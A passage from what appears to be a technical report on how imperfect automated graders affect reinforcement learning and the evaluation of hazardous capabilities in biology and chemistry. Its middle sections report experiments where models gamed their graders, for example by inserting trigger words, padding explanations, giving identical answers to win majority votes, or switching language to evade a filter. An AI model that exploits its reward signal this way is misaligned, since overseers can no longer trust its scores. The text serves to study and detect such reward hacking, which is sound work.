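Reversing a whole group is also a relatively mild error. It turns every push in that group into an equal push in the opposite direction, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average push still points the right way at 60% of its full strength. Errors on individual answers distort the ranking within a group and seem to do more damage. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the model finished at 88.4% with accurate verdicts, 88.3% with 10% of whole groups reversed, and 86.3% with the verdicts on 10% of individual answers reversed. The last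 figure rests on only two training runs.

Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so a mistake in one pass could cancel out in the next. A real grader with a blind spot repeats the same mistake. When they used language models as graders instead, the trained model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both graders accepted more than 90% of right answers, but the smaller one had lower precision. They ran each comparison only once and can't say which property of the graders caused the gap.

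Models also differ in how many wrong rewards they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which one model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Another model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

An improvement after training doesn't show that the success signal was informative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Random rewards have J = 0, so they should have taught it nothing. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could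 reproduce the rest for more than half of the set. An evaluator can test whether the signal caused an improvement by repeating the training with random verdicts.

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats false acceptances and false rejections separately and proposes two corrections. The "backward" correction replaces each verdict with (verdict − F)/J, which equals the true reward on average. It needs both error rates, and dividing by J magnifies random variation when J is small. The "forward" correction adjusts the training update instead and needs only the false-rejection rate. Both improved results in the paper's experiments, and the forward correction was more stable under heavy noise.

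To estimate the false-rejection rate, Cai and colleagues send some of the rejected answers to a second grader. In mathematics, that grader can consult a reliable answer key, but for a hazardous task it would be another stand-in, and its errors would carry over into the correction. Both methods also assume that a grader's chance of error is the same for all right answers and the same for all wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that when the grader's errors instead followed the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

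## Grader errors that a model learns to exploit

Two graders can accept the same share of wrong answers but affect training very differently if one errs at random and the other accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on the question or on a feature of the answer, such as its wording or format. Random errors occur at constant rates during training because the model can't learn to trigger them. But the model can learn to produce or avoid the feature behind a systematic error, which changes the grader's error rates.

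Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are right, and a filter accepts all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The first training set then has 200 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Assume the trained model reproduces this mixture exactly, so 833 of its next 1,000 answers are right. If the filter's errors are random, it accepts only about 8 of the 167 wrong answers, and 99% of the second training set is right. If the filter instead accepts wrong answers because they contain a stock phrase, all 167 now contain the phrase and it accepts them all. Its false-acceptance rate has risen from 5% to 100%, and the second training set is still only 83% right. Yet this filter looks better if judged by its acceptance rate, because it accepts 100% of the second batch, while the filter with random errors accepts 84%.

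People usually call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the grader. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a stricter definition, under which the grader's score must rise while the share of right answers falls. Let *a* be the share of answers that the grader accepts and *h* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is a(1 − h), which falls when:

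a × dh/dt > (1 − h) × da/dt

The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong answers make up more of the accepted set, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the grader accepts more answers. If acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 30% to 60%, accuracy falls from 28% to 24%.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

To measure the effects of systematic grading errors, Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose true answers are always available, and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. They trained two models with a variant of the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier. Training used only the faulty grader's scores, while an accurate grader scored the same answers separately.

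Training with an inaccurate grader can go wrong in at least three ways. In a *delay*, the model learns more slowly but ends near the score it would have reached with an accurate grader. In a *plateau*, its true score rises and then stalls well below that level. In a *collapse*, its true score falls, sometimes almost to zero.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, final score | OLMo3-7B, final score | Outcome |
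|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
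| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Calling one of these results a delay understates it. When the grader randomly rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps, and Gupta and Joshi classify that run as having a lower final score.

Systematic false rejections did surprisingly little harm, because the models found ways around them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay. A model can't get around the grader this way if it rejects every answer to a whole class of questions.

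Accepting near misses caused a plateau because it gave the models an easier target than the exact sum. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly all of their wrong answers, so almost every answer in a group earned the same reward and the models had little left to learn from. The models did not collapse, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

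The two keywords had different effects because the models wrote different things around them. The models opened with "Certainly" and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, but with "python" they wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. The reward reinforced this habit, which displaced real arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the feature that makes the grader accept an answer. To calculate it, they use the accurate grader to score each answer relative to the others in its group, then average those scores over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers and trained a separate model on each. Four of them show the pattern:

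| Trigger phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that correlated with good answers led to a plateau. "Reason step by" was common at the start and correlated with bad answers, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" also correlated with bad answers, but it was rarer and disappeared before the model learned to exploit it.

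The grader's initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of how much it would harm the model. The "python" grader accepted very few wrong answers at first but ruined both models, while a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered performance by only three to six points. In another test, accepting near misses on only one side of the true value, rather than both, halved the range of accepted wrong answers but gave worse results, probably because the models learned to overshoot or undershoot. Youden's index, measured before training, does not capture these differences either.

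The same flaw can affect models differently, so a grader that worked for one model may not work for another. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw involving that word did it no harm. But when the grader accepted near misses, the model collapsed at every margin except the smallest, 0.01%.

A model can keep an ability even when its accuracy plateaus. After training with the "Certainly" grader, Qwen solved 64.3% of sums on its first attempt but 90.0% within sixteen attempts, almost the same as the 91.0% it reached after training with an accurate grader. After training with the "python" grader, it solved only 4.0% within sixteen attempts.

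### Predicting the damage before training

Egashira and colleagues planted simple errors in a simple task, and flaws that arise naturally may be harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models of at most 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python problems whose original tests, about three per problem, let some wrong programs through. A second set of models trained on the same problems with about a hundred tests per problem. The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two groups ended only 0.20 points apart. The rate of false acceptances did not grow over 400 training steps. The models wrote the same wrong programs before training, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching the models to exploit the tests. Larger models or longer training might produce different results.

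Zhang could also predict which problems would have false acceptances by sampling 16 programs per problem before training and counting those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, predicted what kind of failure a flawed grader would cause. Their models had to explain why a computer's access policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that decided the outcome. The policy had only 124,416 possible inputs, so a program could work out exactly which features those were.

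Before training, researchers measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. One lenient grader gave full credit if the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features did not lower the score. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Its score from the grader reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had nothing to exploit in graders that scored too low. A language-model judge did no measurable harm in the one run that used it.

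Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring on the harsh side, but their own results weaken the case for it. A grader that misread each feature with a 15% chance tended to score too low, and it left the model with a true score of 0.68 in one run and 0.65 in another, about as bad as with the lenient grader. The lenient grader also did less damage when they repeated the experiment with different software and models, lowering the true score by between 0.02 and 0.10 points instead of the original 0.22.

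Both kinds of advance check require answers whose true score is known. An evaluator could run the check on a harmless task instead of a hazardous one, but it would miss grader flaws that appear only on hazardous answers.

### The blind-spot argument

A grader can also mislead an evaluator without the model learning any trick. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied systems in which a cheap model answers questions and a second model checks the answers. When the checker rejects an answer, a stronger model supplies a replacement, which is then used to train the cheap model. Their argument has four premises:

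1. Training depends only on the grader's verdicts, never on the truth.
2. The model's wrong answers therefore fall into two groups, those the grader rejects and those it accepts.
3. Training corrects the errors that the grader rejects.
4. Training puts no direct pressure on the errors that the grader accepts, because the grader treats them exactly like right answers.

If all four conditions hold, the model's error rate falls towards a floor above zero. Suppose the model gets 40% of questions wrong and the grader misses a quarter of those errors. The grader then rejects 30% of the answers and wrongly accepts another 10%. As training removes the rejected errors, the rejection rate falls to zero and the model appears perfect, but it is still wrong 10% of the time. Self-training could raise that error rate, because it trains the model to imitate the wrongly accepted answers.

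Rajput and colleagues tested the argument on mathematics problems whose known answers they hid from the grader. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the error rate estimated from the grader stayed near 3% in every round, while the true error rate of the delivered answers varied between 14% and 32%. This was a single training run, so the round-by-round rates may not be typical, but the gap between the estimated and true rates is far larger than the sampling error.

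Stronger models' errors were also harder to catch. The same grader accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Stronger models usually make fewer errors, so the total number that got through did not necessarily rise. A stronger grader missed far fewer errors on harder problems, but it rejected 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong.

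The third premise failed in Rajput and colleagues' experiments. Training on the replacements made the real models worse, whichever stronger model supplied the replacements, so they never observed the predicted floor in a real model. They observed it only in a simulation with a simple classifier, where the true error rate settled at 25% while the grader's estimate was below 5%. They acknowledge that this result follows almost automatically from the simulation's design, which kept every question in the grader's blind spot out of the training set.

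The fourth premise is also doubtful, because practice on detected errors may improve a model generally and so fix some undetected ones. In the simulation, errors that the grader missed fell from 33% to 25% of all answers without direct correction. When the model also trained on its own accepted answers, including the wrong ones, missed errors fell only to 30%.

The argument also assumes that the blind spot stays the same throughout training. A real grader's blind spot depends on how the answers look, so it could shrink or grow as the model changes. The first two premises are better supported, and they are enough to show that an evaluator cannot measure a grader's blind spot from the grader's own verdicts.

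### Warning signs without a true score

The usual warning sign of reward hacking is a growing gap between the grader's score and the true score. On a hazardous task, the evaluator sees only the grader's score, which may rise because the model is improving or because it is exploiting the grader.

Moya and colleagues prove that an evaluator cannot detect wrongly accepted answers from training records alone, however detailed they are. A grader could give the same verdicts in two cases, even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training would then proceed identically and leave the same records of answers, verdicts and model weights, so any alarm that uses only those records must go off equally often in both cases. The proof assumes that the evaluator knows nothing else about which answers are right. Detection is still possible, but it requires information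 from outside the training loop, such as the judgment of an expert who reads the answers.

Crude exploitation often leaves visible traces. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model for matching the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy on separate problems rose at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. By then the model had begun giving nearly the same final answer to every problem, and both the reward and a measure of the model's drift from its original version jumped at the collapse.

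*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of the same behaviour. A model asked how much sucrose to dissolve in water correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, because answering 0 every time guaranteed that its answers would agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) treats a reward that climbs quickly and peaks early as a clear sign of reward hacking.

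These signs are useful but ambiguous. An evaluator would also expect reward to rise quickly if training were drawing out a hidden ability. Some exploitation also looks normal. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment read like honest attempts, and a model that begins every answer with "Certainly" would arouse little suspicion.

### A second grader, expert checks and stopping early

An evaluator can score the model with a second grader that was not used in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, notes that a model that has only learned to satisfy its training grader will fail an independent panel. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such a panel, made up of language models, to show that a model was exploiting a weak grader on medical questions. An outside medical benchmark confirmed the finding. When the model was trained with the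 weak grader, its benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When it was trained with a stronger grader, the score kept improving.

The panel can be wrong too, and a model can learn to fool a grader it never trained against. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained with reasoning judges and also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure the true quality of their outputs. Disagreement between the two graders is therefore more informative than agreement. The comparison also has to use answers from late in training. *No Free Checker* warns that training shifts a model's answers towards the grader's mistakes, so an earlier calibration stops being valid.

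Spot checks by experts add information that the grader lacks, and a modest number can help a great deal if the experts judge correctly. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they revealed whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were correct and used this to steer training away from the errors, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

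Other results are less encouraging. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, checking a random 40% of all answers only reduced the error floor from 25% to 22%, because the grader had already judged most of the checked answers correctly. Moya and colleagues checked only accepted answers, on a task where the prompt suggested a wrong answer to copy. Which answers are checked seems to matter at least as much as how many. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which true labels for 20% of problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

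The number of checks can also be impractical. When Egashira and colleagues used the accurate grader at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but this takes about 12,800 verdicts over a full run. Preventing the "python" collapse took the accurate grader at every second step. Experts could not read that many answers, but they could use a smaller sample to estimate how many accepted answers are wrong. If they find no errors in 60 randomly chosen accepted answers, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% contain an error of a kind the experts would notice. The main weakness of this method for a hazardous task is that the experts may not notice some errors, because they can't test the answers either.

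Stopping early can preserve a model's best performance if the evaluator knows when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known correct answers to find when performance peaks, but hazardous tasks lack such a set. An evaluator could instead stop when the reward or the drift from the original model jumps, or when the second grader's score starts to fall. Saving copies of the model throughout training and scoring several of them would also help, since the last one may not be the best.

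Stopping early doesn't help with a plateau, where the model's performance has stalled rather than declined. It can also make the model look less capable than it is. In the test that rejected answers in English, the models earned almost no reward until they found a way around the grader. An evaluator who stopped training before then would have recorded a low score for models that went on to learn the task.

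## Automated graders in place of a real test

A proxy grader is an automated check that replaces a real test of the answer. A pass always means something narrower than "this would work", and how much narrower depends on the kind of grader.

Suppose the task is to make a litre of 0.9% saline, the salt solution that hospitals use in drips. The usual method is to dissolve 9 grams of salt in water and top it up to one litre. Five kinds of grader could assess a model on this task without anyone making the solution.

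| Grader | What acceptance certifies | Typical false acceptance | Typical false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | The answer agrees with the key | "90 grams", if the key has a misprint | Diluting 100 ml of a 9% solution, if the key lists only dry salt |
| Planted mistake | The model found the error that someone put into a procedure | The right step, named only because the model remembers the original text | A real error that was in the procedure all along |
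| Rules or simulation | The answer breaks none of the programmed rules | "90 grams", because that much salt also dissolves | Diluting a 9% solution, if the program recognises only dry ingredients |
| Model as judge | The judge found the answer convincing | A fluent explanation that gives 90 grams | A correct answer that is unusually brief |
| Agreement among answers | The model gives this answer more often than any other | "0.9 grams", if the model usually takes 0.9% to mean 0.9 grams per litre | "9 grams", for the same reason |

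### A match with a known answer

Matching an answer key is the same as being correct only if the key is right and includes every right answer. That is realistic when the answer is a number, but rarely when it is a laboratory procedure. *BioPlanner* notes that scientists can describe an experiment correctly in many ways, and it uses a language model to convert written procedures into simplified program steps that are easier to compare.

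A language model can also judge whether an answer means the same as the key. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) tests biological discovery using a judge model that sees the correct answer beside the tested model's answer and scores their agreement from 1 to 5. The judge's scores passed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human grader, which was based on the work of three human experts. Grading is much easier with a key. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) found that a model that struggles to find the flaw in a solution can often find it when it also sees a reference solution.

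A published procedure may not work as written, so it can be a poor answer key. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, built 149 tasks from changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments. Their company, Benchling, says in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that these changes got the procedures to work. If the answer key is the original text, the grader accepts a model that has memorised the faulty version and rejects one that has corrected it, so self-training would teach the model to repeat the fault.

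If the key omits a correct method, the grader wrongly rejects that method every time the model uses it. The model may learn to use the listed method instead, as Egashira and colleagues' models did when their grader rejected answers in English. But if the evaluator uses the same key to score the model before training, the score will understate the ability of a model that prefers the unlisted method. On a hazardous task, specialists would most want to know about a workable method they had not thought of.

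Multiple-choice questions avoid disputes over wording, but a correct choice shows only that the model preferred the right option to the wrong ones listed. FutureHouse, which made the biology test LAB-Bench, found it hard to write good wrong options and recommends checking multiple-choice results by having people grade open answers. Grading only a short final answer can also miss a serious gap. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* points out that a response can reach the right overall conclusion but overlook an important limitation of the experiment.

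### A planted mistake

An evaluator can take a harmless procedure that works, change one detail and ask the model to find the error. The evaluator already knows the error, so nobody has to carry out the procedure to grade the answer.

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 biology procedures with one planted mistake each. Each mistake was a wrong value or reagent, a missing step, a contradiction between two steps, or an instruction too vague to follow. Five reviewers with doctorates checked a fifth of the procedures, including whether the reference correction was valid.

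Finding a mistake was easier than fixing it. Claude Opus 5 had the best average of the models that worked without extra software. It named the type of mistake correctly 64.9% of the time, but its repairs scored 45.4 out of 100, with half credit for partial repairs. When a step was missing, the figures were 78.4% and 38.9. A filter that checked only whether the model had identified the mistake would therefore accept many answers that could not correct the procedure. Grading the repair is harder, since a mistake can have several valid repairs. Li and colleagues used two language models to compare each repair with the reference, which reintroduces the problems of a model judge.

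Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones people make. To test this, Li and colleagues collected 259 errors from procedures written by teams in a synthetic biology competition. Neither set was clearly easier for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It identified 50.8% of the planted mistakes and 43.6% of the natural ones, but its repairs scored 35.9 on the planted mistakes and 39.5 on the natural ones.

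Practice on planted mistakes also improved performance on natural ones. The researchers' own system, which runs on the same DeepSeek model, compared its repairs of 400 planted mistakes with the reference corrections and stored the lessons as notes, without changing the model's weights. Its score for identifying natural mistakes rose from 54.4% to 76.8%, and its score for repairing them rose from 45.8 to 55.5. This is good evidence that planted mistakes can draw out a more general ability, though the test leaves out the messiest cases because the experts kept only natural errors with one clear defect and a defensible correction.

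A model can pass such a test by remembering the original text and noticing the edit. OpenAI made this less likely in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) by using unpublished procedures. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* explains that BioLP-Bench also contains harmless changes, which the model has to ignore. These make the test harder to pass from memory. The best of the four open models in that report scored 25.0%. Even a high score would show only that a model can troubleshoot someone else's procedure, and writing a working one from scratch may take other skills.

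### Rules and simulations

A program can reject answers that break known constraints, for example when quantities don't add up or a volume is too large for its container. *K-Bench* (2026) mentions one such test, PhysDox, which checks whether proposed ways of measuring the body's signals are physically feasible.

These checks miss any error that doesn't break a rule. Li and colleagues convert procedures into code for laboratory machines, check the code against each machine's limits and run it in a simulator if one exists. They warn that valid code can carry out a scientifically invalid experiment. One of their sample mistakes changes an incubation temperature from 37°C to 4°C, and the code would still pass on any machine that can hold 4°C. Their system produced code that passed the device checks for 63.3% of the steps meant for machines. Model judges scored the code 53.8 out of 100 on whether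 it did what the experiment required.

A rule check rejects some valid procedures when its rules are incomplete. The *LabCompiler* system recognises 26 types of laboratory action and hands a step to a person if no machine supports it. A filter that could not hand steps to a person would reject a valid procedure because of one unfamiliar step.

Simulation certifies most in cyber exercises, where the model's attack actually runs against a practice computer.

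### A model as judge

Without an answer key or a set of rules, an evaluator can ask another model whether the answer looks right. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), the judge's instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore length, and answer yes or no. Only accuracy bears directly on whether the answer would work, and a wrong answer can do well on the other five qualities. A rubric from specialists gives the judge more guidance. In preliminary tests described in RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a judge with such a rubric matched human experts.

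Such a judge has difficulty catching one wrong quantity in a fluent answer. In a test where every procedure contained a planted mistake, Claude Opus 5 identified the type of mistake 79.4% of the time when it was a wrong value or reagent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 52.0% of the time. The test didn't measure whether the models could recognise a correct procedure, which a judge must also do. *BioProBench*, which draws on 27,000 biology procedures, also found that models struggle with precise measurements. Other errors are even harder to detect from a written answer. Benchling describes models that treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and a judge with the same gap in practical knowledge would probably accept the answer.

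In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of questions with known answers. They rate a judge by its *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 5% of all answers are right and 32% of the accepted ones are, the judge's gain is 27 points.

Models gained least from judging their own answers, a little more from judging those of related models, and most from judging those of unrelated models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. Part of the reason may be that recent models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models,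 compared with 1–2% for two older model families.

Judges helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. They helped less with specialised science questions, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. Many hazardous tasks in biology and chemistry are probably more like the science questions, although Lu and colleagues tested only short answers and models of up to 72 billion parameters.

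Wu and Raghunathan found the same weakness in science. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 1.5% of their hardest science questions alone, and 2.1% when it could repeatedly check and revise its answers. On a somewhat easier set, the figures were 11.5% and 11.4%. The scores an untrained judge gave also rose from one round of revision to the next while accuracy stagnated. Training the judge to find faults raised the results on the two sets to 21.0% and 42.4%. A model can therefore learn to judge, but this training needed reference solutions.

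Newer work in the natural sciences reports more encouraging agreement between model judges and experts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts re-graded a sample of the cases the judges had graded, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. This supports using a model in place of an expert reader, but not in place of a real test.

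Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, had three models and three people score how comprehensive each answer was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). That average is a rough standard because the people agreed so little, but the models' consistency clearly didn't come from matching it.

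An evaluator can measure a judge's errors more directly by planting mistakes. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gives judges a verified piece of work alongside versions with planted mistakes and counts how often they prefer the original. Running this test on harmless material shows which kinds of mistake a judge misses before anyone uses that judge as a filter.

### Agreement and self-grading

If no other judge is available, the evaluator can sample many answers from the model and accept the most common one. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model answers the saline question correctly 30 times in 100 and spreads the other 70 answers evenly over ten wrong values, each wrong value appears only 7 times, so the evaluator accepts the right answer.

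Majority voting fails when the model consistently makes the same mistake. Suppose the correct answer is 9 grams, and the model answers 0.9 grams 60 times, 9 grams 30 times and something else 10 times. The filter accepts 60 of the 70 wrong answers and none of the 30 right ones, which gives a Youden's index of −0.86. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, reinforcement learning on these verdicts would drive accuracy towards zero. Sampling more answers only makes 0.9 grams more certain to win. Voting is also harder for long procedures, because two of them rarely match word for word and something has to decide which ones agree.

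Qi and colleagues had the model vote on each answer separately. In their logic-puzzle experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. The researchers counted an answer as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable, counted it as wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable, and discarded it otherwise.

In a test on 50 right and 50 wrong answers, this grader accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones before training, for an accuracy of 55% and a Youden's index of 0.10. After one round of self-training, it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which raised its accuracy to 72% and the index to 0.44. The model improved at both grading and solving, even though its initial verdicts were barely better than chance.

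| Training | Puzzles solved, own verdicts | Puzzles solved, true solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round on easy puzzles | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| A second round on harder puzzles | 44.8% | 53.3% |

With the same amount of training, self-grading scored about 6 points lower than the true solutions after one round and 8.5 points lower after two. Repeating the easy puzzles for three self-graded rounds reached 44.1%, still below a single round with the true solutions.

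Self-grading mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, it solved 78.0% of them before training and 78.8% after three rounds. Much of its ability was therefore present before training, but detecting it required someone who could recognise the right answer among the 32 attempts.

Repeated votes remove random variation but not consistent misjudgements. In separate tests with two models, taking the majority of three verdicts changed the judge's accuracy by less than two points. Raising the threshold for accepting an answer helped more, since it discards answers with divided verdicts, but a very high threshold left too few examples for training. The wording of the judge's instructions could matter far more. A 27-billion-parameter model judged between 68.3% and 90.0% of 60 puzzle answers correctly, depending on which of four prompts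 it received. Without true labels, an evaluator could not have known which prompt to choose.

Self-grading also needs a reasonably capable model. A model with a billion parameters accepted only 16 of 50 right answers, and training on its own verdicts raised its score from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, while training on true solutions raised it to 12.5%. At lower thresholds, training on its own verdicts reduced its score. The gain was also small when the 4-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture that included more open-ended problems, such as proofs and science questions. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, though they could not rule out a mismatch between the training and test problems.

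### When the judge knows less than the model

If the model under test is the strongest available, any other judge is likely to know less. Human specialists cannot always supply the missing knowledge. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that top models exceeded the expert baselines on three biology tests without tools.

If a developer removed hazardous material from the judge's training data, the judge may be weaker on the subject than its general ability suggests. Self-training then improves the model under test while the judge stays the same, which can widen the gap between them.

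A judge that knows less than the model may reject a correct method it has never encountered and accept a wrong quantity it cannot check. If it mostly rejects answers that go beyond its knowledge, the score could level off near the judge's ability, making the model appear to have reached its limit.

Training the judge can narrow the gap, at least in mathematics. Wu and Raghunathan used judges of different sizes to guide an 8-billion-parameter model as it revised its solutions. The model solved 26.4% of problems with a trained 4-billion-parameter judge and 27.4% with a trained 8-billion-parameter judge. An evaluator could train a judge on harmless science questions in the same way, but could not safely confirm that the judge's skill carried over to hazardous ones.

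### When a refusal counts as a failed answer

A judge trained to avoid dangerous subjects may refuse to grade an answer. If the grading software records a missing verdict as a failure, correct answers that the judge refuses to grade are marked wrong. These errors are likely to be systematic, because a complete and specific answer looks more dangerous than a vague one. In reinforcement learning, they would push the model towards vague answers.

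Missing verdicts can be common enough to matter. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, one judge returned a usable verdict on 99.50% of 21,600 answers. Another did so on 95.47%, leaving 979 answers without a grade from that judge. A verdict can be missing because the judge refused or because the software could not read its reply, so evaluators need to record the reason. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the handling of unreadable verdicts as part of a judge's reliability.

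When a judge model refuses to grade some answers, leaving them out can still give the wrong success rate. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the judge is always correct when it gives a verdict but refuses to grade 12 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 8%. Leaving them out gives 8 of 80, or 10%, which is half the true rate. The evaluator can instead report a range, from 8% if every ungraded answer was wrong to 28% if every one was right.

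## Harmless substitute tasks in biology and chemistry

An automated grader has to judge a hazardous answer without anyone trying it out. An evaluator can instead give the model a harmless *surrogate task* and try out its answers. The surrogate task is useful if it requires similar skills to the hazardous one.

Substitute tasks can be written or physical. A written task consists of questions about ordinary laboratory work, and the evaluator compares the model's answers with an expert's key. In a physical task, someone carries out harmless laboratory work with the model's help, and the evaluator measures the result. Only physical tasks test whether an answer works, but they are so expensive that evaluators mostly rely on written ones.

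### From the harmless task to the hazardous one

The evaluator never sees an attempt at the hazardous task, so a surrogate matters only because of what it implies. If a model succeeds at the harmless task, the evaluator concludes that it has the skill that the hazardous one needs. This conclusion assumes that:

- both tasks draw on the same skills
- they are about equally difficult
- the surrogate leaves out no decisive step
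- success on the surrogate does not depend on public sources that are missing for the hazardous task.

Two tasks can look alike to a specialist and still require different skills. Vaccaro and colleagues would first check a surrogate against similar harmless tasks, and they suggest measuring similarity by describing many tasks along the same dimensions. The surrogate would then have to predict performance on the similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 on new data. That is a low bar, because at an R² of 0.25, knowing the surrogate score removes only a quarter of the squared error in predicting the other score, which makes the typical error about 13% smaller.

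Difficulty is hard to judge even for harmless tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used expert advice and pilot tests to plan a laboratory trial for novices. They assumed that 18.8% of novices with only the internet would complete three core tasks, and 40.4% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Yet one of the three tasks, growing cells, was much easier than they expected. An evaluator who compares a surrogate with a hazardous task that nobody is allowed to attempt has even less evidence. A surrogate that is easier than the hazardous task overstates the model's ability, while a harder one may make a capable model look safe.

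When test makers remove hazardous material, they may remove the decisive step of the task. The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used set of written questions, excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore interprets the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

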